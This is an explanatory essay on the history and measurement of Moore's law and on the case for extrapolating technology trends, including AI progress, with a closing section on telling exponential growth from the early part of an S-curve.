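# Moore's law and the case for extrapolating technology trends

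## Moore's 1965 forecast and the argument built on it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in April 1965 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, a four-page article in the trade magazine *Electronics*. It is an observed trend rather than a law of nature, and Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) describes it as having held for more than fifty years. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, reports that data through 2025 show a definite slowing in the growth of transistor counts on processors.

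Writers outside the chip industry use Moore's law as a yardstick, as Martindale (2026) does in *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's Law*. They also use it as a precedent, arguing that if engineers kept one exponential trend going for half a century, forecasters can project other such trends with some confidence. The strength of that precedent depends first on what Moore forecast in 1965 and on what grounds.

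### Components and yield

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a complete electronic circuit made as one piece of silicon. Before chips, engineers wired separate parts together on a board by hand. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, defined a component as any of those parts: a transistor (an electrically controlled switch), a resistor, a diode or a capacitor. Early chips often held more resistors than transistors. People began counting only transistors later, with designs that needed few other parts.

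The factory prints many copies of a circuit onto a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cuts the wafer into chips. Some copies do not work, usually because of dust or a printing flaw, and the share that do work is called the yield. In the early 1960s, yields were only 10 to 20 percent even for single transistors. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled that critics used that figure to argue against the whole idea of integration. If one transistor works with probability 0.2, they argued, a circuit of eight works with probability 0.2 to the eighth power, so fewer than three circuits in a million would work.

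The critics had treated the eight failures as independent events. But a flaw the size of a transistor can destroy two neighbours as easily as one, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack explained in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015). A chip with eight closely packed transistors therefore had about the same yield as a single transistor. Once a circuit covers an area much larger than a typical flaw, the risks to its different parts become nearly independent, and yield drops fast as the chip grows.

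### Why the cost curve is U-shaped

Moore's article rests on this balance. Suppose it costs an amount C to make one chip, working or not, and the chip has n components and a yield of y(n). Then

cost per working component = C / (n × y(n)).

For simple circuits, the yield hardly changes as the number of components, n, grows. The cost of the piece of silicon and its package, C, is also about the same whether they contain five components or ten. The cost per component therefore falls almost in proportion to 1/n. Past a certain point, the yield falls faster than n rises, so the cost per component increases.

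In *Notes on Moore's Law*, Hoff (2016), an early Intel engineer, shows how sharply the cost per component can rise as chips get larger. The example starts with a wafer that has room for 200 chips and a yield of 10 percent, which gives 20 good chips. If the area of each chip doubles, fewer than 100 fit on the wafer, the yield falls to nearly 1 percent (10 percent squared), and the wafer gives about one good chip. That chip has twice the components but costs about twenty times as much, so each component costs about ten times as much.

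A textbook simplification, which is not in Moore's article, shows how the curve moves. If flaws fall at random, with an average of one fatal flaw for every m components, the yield of chips with n components is roughly e^(−n/m). If each chip costs C to make, whether or not it works, the cost per working component is C × e^(n/m) / n, which is lowest when n = m. Halving the density of flaws doubles m, so the bottom of the U moves to twice as many components per chip and half the cost per component.

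Moore drew these curves from estimates of manufacturing cost. In 1962 components were cheapest on chips that held about ten of them. By 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 per chip, and Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. His original forecast was about this cost-minimizing number of components, not the largest number that could fit on a chip or the speed of a computer.

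### Doubling times and the logarithmic scale

To carry the optimum forward ten years, Moore needed a rule for its growth, and chose a constant yearly factor. Growth of that kind is exponential. If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, its size after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

If a quantity N starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then ln N(t) = ln N₀ + rt, where r = ln 2 / T is the yearly log growth rate. This is the equation of a straight line with slope r, which is why people who study exponential trends plot them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 32,000 to 64,000.

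Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in component counts within a decade. The table starts from 64 components, roughly the number on Fairchild's most complex chip in 1965. Moore's article gives a doubling time of 12 months, which he revised to 24 months in 1975. A popular later version uses 18 months.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings in ten years | Growth over ten years | 64 components become |
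|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 10 | about 1,000-fold | about 65,500 |
| 18 months | 59% | 6.7 | about 100-fold | about 6,500 |
| 24 months | 41% | 5 | 32-fold | about 2,000 |

Lengthening the doubling period from 12 months to 24 halves the number of doublings over the same span, which reduces the total growth to its square root. On a logarithmic chart the two forecasts are lines of different slope, and a reader can easily miss that one ends at a value 32 times the other. Moore acknowledged in 2006 that the "rather obscure" base-two scale of his 1965 graph had made it hard to see that the line ran from sixty components to sixty thousand.

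### Five points and a line to 1975

That graph showed real chips, not the cost optimum itself. As Moore reconstructed his reasoning in 1995, costs rise so steeply beyond the optimum that the most complex chip on sale at any time could not be far past it. Actual products could therefore stand in for the cheapest point on the curve.

Moore based his forecast on five devices, all from Fairchild. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* gives their component counts as 1, 7, 18, 34 and 58, for the years 1959 and 1962 to 1965. The first is a single transistor, not an integrated circuit. Moore included it because chip-making had grown out of the planar process, which builds transistors flat in the silicon surface. Growth from 1 to 58 components in six years is a doubling about every 12.3 months. Moore rounded this to a yearly doubling, expected the pace to stay roughly steady for at least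 a decade, and predicted 65,000 components for 1975.

Tuomi noted in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the article runs together two arguments, one from cost curves and the other from existing chips. They give different answers. On the cost curves, the optimum rises from 10 to 50 components in three years, which means it doubles every 15 or 16 months. At that pace it would reach about 11,000 by 1975, a sixth of Moore's figure. Moore's estimate of 1,000 for 1970 is also lower than the 1,600 that yearly doubling from 50 would produce. The optima were rough readings from rough curves, so the gap does not refute the forecast, but it does show how much a ten-year projection can depend on which few points the forecaster uses.

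Besides extrapolating the trend, Moore devoted most of the article's technical argument to whether any physical obstacle would interfere with it before 1975. Existing methods could place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 250,000 components per square inch. At that density, 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were usually an inch or more across. Moore argued that low yields had no fundamental cause and that "only the engineering effort is needed" to raise them. He also argued that the chips would not overheat, because a flat circuit has a cooling surface close to every source of heat, and that smaller parts could run faster for the same power per unit of area.

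Moore gave the economics less attention, though he allowed that it might be cheaper to build large systems from several smaller chips in separate packages. Tuomi points out that the article leaves out the cost of building factories and in effect assumes unlimited demand. This is a fair complaint, since the forecast's reasoning is otherwise all about cost.

Moore did not expect his forecast to be very precise. The article grew out of an internal paper that, according to Laws (2015) in *Moore's Law@50*, was meant to encourage Fairchild's customers to design the newest chips into their computers. The article's main message was that integrated circuits would become cheap. The forecast still proved fairly accurate. By 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, half the number forecast, which is only one year behind on a trend that doubles every year.

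### The argument in steps

Later writers took over the straight line and mostly left the wafer dimensions and the heat calculations behind. What remains is a general argument about technology, which runs in four steps:

1. Some measure of a technology has grown exponentially for a long time.
2. The growth got past many obstacles that informed people expected to stop it.
3. So the growth will probably continue at about the same rate.
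4. Another technology whose record forms a similar line will probably continue too.

The opening claim depends on the choice of measure and on whether the data fit an exponential better than other curves. The next section, on what Moore's law has been taken to say, covers the measure. The section after that covers the fit, because growth that will later level off (an S-curve) can look exponential at first.

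Moore's own career supplies good evidence for the claim about obstacles. At Fairchild, he had shown that yields would fall to zero on wafers wider than three-quarters of an inch, because the silicon crystal deteriorated quickly with size. By 2006 the industry was using 300-millimetre wafers, about sixteen times as wide. Some engineers, including Moore, had also expected conventional optics to fail once the features on a chip shrank to one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre), but by 1995 companies were building factories for features a quarter of that size. In an interview for The Irish Times' *Moore's Law, still proving itself true after 50 years* (2015), Moore spoke of "all kinds of barriers we could always see". What these cases prove depends on how the industry got past each barrier. If each took a new technology or much more money, getting past the next one needs its own explanation.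 The sections on successive S-curves and on what kept Moore's law going examine this.

The argument depends most on step 3, the inference from past to future. Astral Codex Ten's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defends a version of this inference. It argues that everyone agrees exponential growth eventually ends, but people who announce the end are often early. For instance, United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. The essay concludes that forecasters should use what they know about the causes of a trend and, if they don't understand those causes, assume the trend will last about as long again as it already has.

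In its simplest form, this rule of thumb, which the essay calls Lindy's Law, gives a trend that has run for *a* years a probability of *a* / (*a* + *s*) of running for at least *s* more. The essay dates the rapid improvement of AI from 2019 and so gives it a 22 percent chance (1 − 7/9) of stopping within two years. In 1965, Moore's trend was six years old, so its chance of lasting another ten was 6/16, or about 38 percent. Someone who knew only the trend should therefore have bet against his forecast. Moore could justify better odds only because he knew from the engineering that there was room on the wafer and that the problem of dirt could be solved.

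Moore also provided a counterexample. In 1975 he remarked that wafers had been growing about as fast as chips and could be expected to keep growing. A colleague at Intel later pointed out that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. The trend did not continue, even though the industry, technology and forecaster were the same as for Moore's law. One success and one failure are too few to estimate an error rate, which requires a large collection of past forecasts. The section on how far forecasts from past trends have missed examines such collections, and the section after the causes of Moore's law covers where the law itself has slowed.

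The last step of the argument applies the lesson to something else, very often AI. In a 2005 review, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026), the economist John Quiggin identified Moore's law as the key to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's argument that computers would equal and then far surpass human reasoning. Newer versions use measurements of AI itself. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, updated in March 2026, tracks the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. It reports that this length, called the time horizon, has doubled every seven months since 2019, and it extends the trend to tasks of 8 hours in 2027 and 167 hours in 2029. The same page already credits AI agents with coding tasks of more than fourteen hours, so progress had passed the trend line before 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*,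 a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar inference without using the trend in chips. He argues that a decade of evidence links more computing power to more capable models, and that one or two more years of the same would probably bring what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

A straight line on a logarithmic chart is weak grounds for such a transfer unless the two technologies also share whatever kept the first one improving. There is also a selection problem, since people cite Moore's law because it lasted, and nobody could easily have picked it out in the early 1960s. Moore remembered a 1964 panel at which one executive forecast that the industry would make 750 million logic gates (basic switching circuits) a year, another that a single wafer would hold 250,000 of them, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together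 these figures implied that the whole industry's yearly output would cost $30,000 to manufacture. Moore thought the first forecast perceptive and the second ridiculous, but the first turned out to be far too low and the industry achieved the second. Two later sections evaluate the transfer to AI, one for computing power and one for capability, and the last section discusses what evidence would justify it.

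## What Moore's law has been taken to say

People have called at least four claims Moore's law. The claims differ in what doubles and how fast, so the same data can match one and be far from matching another.

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 12 months |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chip on sale | 24 months, from about 1980 |
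| David House of Intel | Performance of a chip | 18 months |
| Popular version of the 1990s | Computing power per dollar | 18 months |

### From the cheapest chip to the most complex

In 1965 Moore forecast that by 1975 components would be cheapest on chips that held 65,000 of them. When he reviewed the forecast at an engineering conference ten years later, he left out the cost curves. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) plotted the component counts of "complex integrated circuits" against the year each one appeared. He may not have noticed the change. In a later recollection quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he described even the 1965 forecast as predicting a thousand-fold rise for "the most complex circuits available commercially".

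The new measure is easier to satisfy because a manufacturer can set a record for complexity with an expensive chip that hardly anyone buys. Such a chip would not count as evidence under the 1965 definition. By 1979 Moore labelled the curve a limit. Tuomi notes that most of the Intel chips from 1977 and 1978 on Moore's 1979 graph were below it, some by a factor of ten and others by a factor of a thousand.

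The 1975 graph also has no points for 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that no product of that period came close to what factories could have made. According to Tuomi, Moore said this was because a chip's package had room for only so many wires and engineers could not think of complex chips that would sell in large numbers. The industry later got around both problems with pocket calculators and memory chips.

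Leaving those years out makes sense if the curve shows what factories could achieve, but not if it is meant as evidence of steady growth, because only chips near the line are plotted. Readers soon forgot this distinction. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in the journal *Science* with a caption that no longer mentioned the restriction to complex chips.

### How Moore revised the rate

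In 1965 Moore had extended a line. In 1975 he split the growth into its causes and asked how long each would last.

The largest chips had about 20 times the area of the first planar transistor of 1959. The lines on them had also become finer, from about 25 micrometres wide in 1961 to 5 micrometres in 1975. When both the lines and the gaps between them shrink, the number of components that fit in a given area rises with the square of the improvement. From a line fitted to these data, Moore put the gain over the whole period at 32-fold. Together the two causes give

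20 × 32 = 640.

But sixteen years of annual doubling amount to 2^16, or about 65,000. That leaves a factor of about 100, which Moore credited to "circuit and device cleverness". On early chips, wiring and the barriers that isolate components took up much of the surface. Engineers had learned to fill more of that space with working components, and to make the components nearly as small as the printing process allowed.

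| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Multiple | Doublings | What Moore expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | The same pace |
| Finer dimensions | 32 | 5.0 | The same pace |
| Cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 | Another factor of four at most |
| All three | about 65,000 | 16 | A doubling every two years by about 1980 |

Moore had a separate argument for each row. He thought chips could keep growing because engineers could go on reducing the flaws that ruin large ones, as he had argued in 1965. He saw no basic problem with shrinking dimensions until lines reached about one micrometre, which left room for at least as much improvement as the previous fifteen years had brought.

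Cleverness, by contrast, had little left to contribute after the arrival of a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device (CCD). A CCD stores data as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. The components inside the array need no contacts of their own, so designers can pack the electrodes as tightly as the printing process permits, which leaves little empty space to reclaim.

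Without cleverness, the other two causes account for 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months. Moore did not show this calculation, but its result is close to his conclusion that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years". Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* gives another explanation, that Moore lowered the slope to reflect the processors then in design. His paper attributes the slowdown to the packing of components, not to those processors.

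A forecaster who had only the published line would have assumed that the count would keep doubling every year and predicted 67 million components for 1985. Moore made a better forecast, "several million", because he had identified the part of the trend that was about to stop.

### The chip behind the 1975 figures

The last point on Moore's graph was a CCD memory with 16,384 bits, which Intel was about to introduce. Tuomi objects that Moore plotted this chip at roughly 32,000 components but based his calculations on 64,000. On this view, the hundred-fold contribution from cleverness is partly spurious, because it accounts for growth to a 64,000-component chip that did not exist.

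Moore's wording is a partial defence. He wrote that under annual doubling, complexity "should have increased" about 65,000-fold, so the factor of 100 is what the law required, not a measurement. But a few lines later he treated the factor as an engineering achievement and ranked it above larger chips and finer lines.

Which of the three factors contributed most depends on how the chip's components are counted. If it had 32,000 components, cleverness contributed a factor of 50, still the largest. If each bit counts as one component, the chip had 16,384, cleverness contributed a factor of 26, and finer lines contributed more. The growth rate hardly changes, with components doubling about every 13 months from 1959 to 1975 by the first count and about every 14 by the second. Tuomi's objection therefore weakens Moore's account of the causes more than the case for the trend.

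A CCD was also a doubtful test of the forecast. According to an article from the Electrochemical Society, the forecast of 65,000 had technically come true, but the technology was "well out of the mainstream" and the pace between 1965 and 1975 had slowed to a doubling every 17 months. At that pace, 64 components in 1965 would become about 8,500 in 1975, an eighth of the forecast. The Intel 8080, the processor in some of the first personal computers, had only 4,500 transistors.

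CCD memories then failed in the market. Natural background radiation could corrupt the small charges that held the data, and Intel stopped making its CCD memory after a few months. Moore had expected these chips to provide the last gains from cleverness and keep the number of components per chip rising quickly for a few more years. Without them, annual doubling ended almost at once. By the late 1970s the number was doubling about every two years, as he had forecast, but from a lower level.

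An early slowdown has a lasting effect on the number of components. Five more years of annual doubling would have multiplied the 1975 count by 32, while five years at the slower rate multiply it by only 5.7. From 1980 on, the two paths rise at the same rate, so the path with the later slowdown stays 5.7 times as high as the other. Moore expected a gradual slowdown, so his 1975 forecast was off by less than that. The forecast still looks successful if judged only by the growth rate, but too high if judged by the number of components in a given later year.

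Moore's accuracy also came partly from seeing products a year or two before outsiders did. The CCD memory was not yet on sale when he analysed it, and the last point on his 1965 graph was a circuit still in development. Someone extending another person's published curve does not have this advantage.

### Where eighteen months came from

Semiconductor Engineering traces the most quoted doubling time to David House, an Intel executive, rather than to Moore. It dates the figure to around 1975 and adds that Moore never formally agreed to it. Tuomi reports that Moore recalled a colleague combining the two-year doubling of components with increases in processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second.

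If performance is proportional to the number of transistors times the clock speed, its doublings per year are the sum of theirs. Transistor counts double every two years, which contributes half a doubling a year. For performance to double every 18 months, or two-thirds of a doubling a year, clock speed has to contribute the remaining sixth by doubling every six years. Until the mid-2000s, designers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip because of Dennard scaling, the rule that power per unit of area stays constant as transistors shrink.

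Tuomi doubts this origin because people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. But a slow rise is enough to produce the 18-month figure. In the data Tuomi uses, the clock speed of desktop computers grew about four-fold in the first decade, which is a doubling about every five years.

The weak point is the assumption that twice as many transistors do twice as much work at each step. Intel rated its processors in millions of instructions per second, and on Tuomi's fit those ratings rose only about tenfold in the first ten years. They doubled in slightly more than three years, half the pace of House's rule. Instructions are also an uneven unit, since one may handle a single bit or a thousand.

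People then applied the 18-month figure for performance to component counts, where it had no basis. In April 2002 Intel's website stated that Moore's original article had predicted a doubling of transistors every 18 months. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's shared planning document, defined the law the same way, but used a three-year doubling time in its near-term forecasts for processors. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months gives about a hundred-fold increase, while doubling every three years gives about a ten-fold one.

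"I never said 18 months", Moore told an interviewer in 1997, in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*. He never gave that figure for component counts, but in a speech the same year he said that the performance of Intel's processors would double every 18 to 24 months for at least several years.

### Computing power per dollar

During the 1990s, people extended the law from chips to whole computers, and then to the cost of computers. Tuomi cites Bill Gates as saying that processing power on a chip doubles every 18 months, Al Gore as saying the same of computing power in general, and the economist Robert Gordon as saying that the price of computing power halves in that time. Both extensions involve factors that Moore never counted. A computer's speed depends on its memory, disks and software as well as its processor, and its price depends on competition and demand.

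Even the speed of computers is hard to track over decades. Manufacturers set up a common suite of test programs in 1989, but some of them soon wrote software that performed well on the tests but on little else. The organisers replaced the suite in 1992, 1995 and 2001, and each version was incompatible with the last, so no single measure covers the whole period.

Prices raise a similar difficulty. The median price of a desktop computer in the United States roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990, and by 1999 it had fallen back to about its 1978 level. Sticker prices alone therefore don't show the improvement described by Moore's law. To measure it, economists have to estimate what a computer of constant quality would have cost. They can follow the price of one configuration from year to year, or they can infer the value of each feature from price differences between models on sale. If a 100-megahertz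 computer costs $500 more than an otherwise identical 60-megahertz one, economists using the second method value the extra speed at $500.

Studies available around 1990 mostly found that quality-adjusted prices had fallen by 20 to 30 percent a year. Tuomi converts this into a halving every 45 to 32 months and concludes that no one could have derived 18 months from prices. The conversion contains a slip. A price that falls by a fraction d each year halves in

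T = ln 2 / −ln(1 − d) years,

which gives 37 months for a 20 percent fall and 23 months for a 30 percent fall. Tuomi's figures are the doubling times of something that *grows* by 20 or 30 percent a year. His conclusion survives the correction for the computers of the 1980s, but not for those of the 1990s.

| Desktop computer prices, adjusted for quality | Yearly fall | Halving time in Tuomi | Corrected halving time |
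|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2000, by another method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The top three rows come from Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, and the bottom row from Pakes. Their results for the late 1990s cover almost the same years and the same kind of product, yet one doubling time for price-performance is shorter than the rule's 18 months and the other is more than two years longer than that. The doubling time depends at least as much on the method of adjusting for quality as on the computers.

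### One line of processors, several verdicts

The problem is clearest with Intel's processors, because people often use them to illustrate the law. The doubling times below are based on data Tuomi assembled.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors, using only the first and last chips | 1971–2000 | 24.5 months |
| Transistors, fitted trend | First decade of processors | 22 months |
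| Transistors, fitted trend | From the 80386 family on | 33 months |
| Transistors, fitted trend | Pentium to Pentium II | 54 months |
| Instructions per second | 1971–1995 | slightly over 36 months |

The top row runs from the 4004 of 1971, with 2,250 transistors, to the Pentium 4 of 2000, with 42 million. Doubling every two years would have led to 52 million. The actual count grew more than 18,000-fold and ended up about seven months behind that pace. Had the count doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had almost 1.5 billion transistors.

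The shorter periods look far less regular, and part of the late recovery came from Intel's decision to put fast memory on the processor chip. This memory packs transistors more densely than a processor does. In June 1998 Intel introduced a 300-megahertz Celeron with 7.5 million transistors. A few months later a new version with the same clock speed had 19 million, and the additional transistors were memory. Most of the transistors in the Pentium 4 were also memory.

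Performance can also rise without an increase in transistor count. Intel sold a 486 processor rated at 20 million instructions per second in 1989 and another rated at 41 million in 1991, with the same number of transistors. The 486 therefore kept pace with Moore's law if the law means that performance doubles every two years, but not if it means that transistor count does.

Measuring by price gives yet another result. According to an index that Tuomi cites, the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by an average of 35 percent a year from 1985 to 1996, which means it halved every 19 months. That is very close to the popular version of the law. But the price fell 12 percent in 1988 and 66 percent in 1995, so a test over a year or two could have supported a much slower or much faster rate.

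Whether a chip keeps pace with Moore's law also depends on which chip the count starts from. Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* states that chips with 30 billion transistors, on sale in 2017, still complied with Moore's 1975 prediction. Doubling every two years from the 4004 gives 19 billion for 2017, so these chips were ahead of the law. Doubling from the 32,000 components that Moore plotted for 1975 gives 67 billion, more than twice what they had. By contrast, Fortune (2024) called the law "no longer valid" because counts have stopped doubling every two years. A later section covers that slowdown.

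### Whether there was ever one law

Tuomi draws the most sceptical conclusion from this history, that the law "never was valid". There is strong evidence against a single doubling time that holds in every period, and against 18 months for transistor counts in particular. The evidence against a two-year doubling over several decades is weaker, and Tuomi's own end points support such a doubling. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) also finds that the transistor count of Intel processors doubled about every 24 months over forty years.

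A milder reading is that there have been several Moore's laws, each suited to the industry of its time. In 1965 chips competed with circuits that workers wired by hand, so the law was about the cost of a component. By 1975 engineers were making products that no one could have wired by hand, and Moore attributed progress to technical causes. In the 1980s the industry settled on a few standard products, especially dynamic memory chips, and the law came to describe those. The transistor density of 43 such chips, introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, fits a doubling about every 26 months. Moore and his company also had reasons to keep the law current. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore designed it partly as a tool for selling chips and driving innovation. The section on what kept the trend going covers this role.

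This reading fits the documents better than Tuomi's does, because it explains why each version seemed accurate to the people who used it. But it is less useful for extrapolating. If the law changes whenever the industry does, its long record of success is spread across several forecasts. The 26-month figure, for instance, is an after-the-fact description of the trend. The two-year slope deserves more credit because Moore announced it before the data showed the change.

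Kurzweil published a reply to Tuomi in 2003. He argues more generally that the chip is one stage in a much longer growth of computing power per dollar, which the section on successive S-curves examines. That argument does not need a fixed rule for transistors. Uneven doubling times do not refute it, since growth can speed up and slow down and still multiply computing power per dollar enormously over decades. The cost of a given amount of computing fell by a large factor under every estimate in the table of computer prices.

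This defence relies on price-performance, the measure on which the estimates disagree most, but forecasts with dates need a definite rate. The economist Arnold Kling, commenting on Tuomi's article, said that the data pointed to a doubling time nearer three years than 18 months under any formulation, and that the difference matters greatly for long-range predictions like Kurzweil's. Over thirty years, doubling every 18 months gives a million-fold increase, while doubling every three years gives a thousand-fold increase and takes sixty years to reach a million-fold. Kling's "any formulation" goes too far, since the record for transistors is a doubling every 24 months, but the arithmetic applies to any forecast that uses a doubling time to predict a date.

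### What a fair test needs

A claim that Moore's law held or failed can be checked only if the measure, the rate and the period were fixed before anyone looked at the outcome. If the measure isn't fixed, a defender can respond to disappointing transistor counts by pointing to lower prices. A doubling time of "18 to 24 months" allows anything from a 32-fold to a 100-fold increase over a decade. If the period isn't fixed, a critic can choose the Pentium years and a defender can choose the whole span from 1971.

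For chips, the measure has to include a rule for which products count and on what date. Tuomi gives the example of the 16-kilobit dynamic memory chip, which became available in 1976 but shipped in the largest numbers around 1983. Both dates are defensible, but with a doubling every two years, the seven-year gap amounts to a factor of 11. Anyone free to choose a date for each chip can therefore make an irregular trend look steady.

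Moore's 1965 forecast comes closer to this standard than most later versions because it named a measure, a rate and an end date. But when Moore reviewed the forecast in 1975, he did not apply the test he had set. He reported that the cost per function had fallen several thousand-fold since the first integrated circuits, but he did not redraw the U-shaped curves to find the new cheapest point. Instead, he compared the forecast with the most complex chip he could find, a memory that Intel soon withdrew. Tuomi points out that this chip was probably not the cheapest way to buy a component.

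## Telling an exponential from the start of an S-curve

The argument from Moore's law starts with the claim that some measure has grown exponentially for a long time. Sceptics often reply that the same data points could be the lower part of an S-curve. Both curves can fit the data, because an S-curve far below its ceiling is almost the same as an exponential.

### The logistic curve and its matching exponential

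The standard S-curve is the logistic curve,

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

L is the ceiling, and k is the yearly log growth rate at the start. The midpoint, t₀, is the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling and gains most per year. Long before t₀ the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is close to the plain exponential E = L × e^(k(t − t₀)). In terms of E, the logistic formula becomes

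y = E / (1 + E/L).

Multiplying out gives y + yE/L = E, and therefore

y = E × (1 − y/L).

A logistic curve falls below its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 10 percent of its ceiling, the curve is 10 percent below the exponential, and at the midpoint it is 50 percent below. The growth rate falls by the same percentage, from k to k(1 − y/L), where y is the curve's current value and L is its ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes logistic growth as exponential growth minus a quadratic term divided by a large number, the ceiling.

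If a quantity follows a logistic curve and doubles every two years at first, its initial growth rate k is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.347 per year. The time left until the midpoint is ln((L − y)/y) / k, where L is the ceiling and y is the current value. At 10 percent of the ceiling, this is ln 9 / 0.347, or about 6.3 years.

| Share of ceiling reached | Years to midpoint | Shortfall from the exponential | Current doubling time |
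|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.9 | 0.1% | 24.0 months |
| 1% | 13.3 | 1% | 24.2 months |
| 10% | 6.3 | 10% | 26.7 months |
| 25% | 3.2 | 25% | 32 months |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 48 months |

A 10 percent shortfall is less than four months of growth, so a chip that ships four months late produces the same gap. Ordinary measurement errors are often larger. For instance, the two ways of counting the components on Moore's 1975 memory chip differ by a factor of two.

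A forecaster also has to fit the exponential to the data, and the fitted slope hides most of the bend. While the curve climbs from 1 to 10 percent of its ceiling, which takes almost seven years, a straight line on a logarithmic chart can follow it to within 1.3 percent. The line has a doubling time of 25 months, which looks like a healthy trend. Ten years after the curve reaches 10 percent, the line is at 2.8 times the ceiling and the real quantity is at 78 percent of it, so the forecast is too high by a factor of 3.6.

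On an ordinary scale the resemblance lasts even longer. With L = 1, k = 1 and t₀ = 0, the exponential 0.51 × e^(0.69t) stays within 0.02 of the logistic everywhere up to the midpoint. The match is worse on a logarithmic chart, where the exponential is 2.4 times too high five time units before the midpoint. The difficulty of telling the curves apart therefore depends on the errors in the data. If the errors are about the same absolute size throughout, they are large compared with the small early values, and only the last few points help to separate the curves. If they are a few percent of each value, a long record that runs up to the midpoint can reveal the bend, provided that the curve really is logistic.

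### Why growth data hold little information about the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, question that proviso. They write the growth of any S-curve as

y′ = k × H(y) × y,

where y′ is the rate of change and H(y) is a damping term that falls from 1, when y is close to zero, to 0 at the ceiling. Early on H is nearly 1, so the observations pin down k and contain very little information about H. But the ceiling is the point where H reaches zero. To find it, the forecaster has to know how H behaves at values of y that nobody has observed yet.

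For a logistic curve, H(y) = 1 − y/L, a straight line, so three error-free observations determine the whole future. But the assumption that H(y) is a straight line is often false. If H(y) is instead the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L, growth is purely exponential up to half the ceiling, and damping begins only after that. Sandberg and colleagues plot four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, which coincide until each gets close to its ceiling. Before that point, no one could tell them apart, even with infinitely many perfect observations.

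Their simulated epidemics show how this can happen without any artificial formula. In both simulations, 10 percent of people belong to group A and 90 percent to group B. In one, 80 percent of group B is immune. In the other, nobody in group B is, but infected members of that group take ten days to become infectious. The case counts match for about 18 days and then diverge sharply. New technologies may spread in a similar way, since the first buyers can differ from the majority who determine how large the market becomes.

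The choice of formula matters with real data too. *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (2020) compares several S-curves on case counts from China. In all nine cases the logistic curve underestimated the final total, and the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that levels off more slowly, overestimated it. For Shanghai, no formula gave a reliable prediction from data before the midpoint.

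Forecasters who fit an S-curve before its midpoint tend to place the midpoint too early and the ceiling too low. In simulations by Sandberg and colleagues, these fits usually put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast. The estimated ceiling tends towards twice the current level, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint. One paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October, with a total of 14 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Predictions of the peak in world oil production have also tended to be too early. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected it between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters have kept announcing an imminent peak while production has continued to rise. Not all of them fitted a curve directly, so the oil record is weaker evidence about curve-fitting than the simulations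 are.

Given these errors, Sandberg and colleagues advise treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in strongly at low levels and then eases. A forecaster can then say that growth will probably reach at least the estimated ceiling, which is a weaker and safer claim than predicting when growth will end.

### How much of the curve a forecaster has to see

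Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to artificial data generated from logistic curves, varying the size of the errors and how much of the curve the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence.

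That is a respectable forecast, but the rule is hard to apply. A forecaster has to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half of the curve. And because the simulated data came from logistic curves, the rule doesn't account for the chance that the real curve has some other shape. In the example of a two-year doubling, the forecaster would also have to wait until the doubling time had lengthened to four years, and by then a simple exponential forecast would already be too high by a factor of two.

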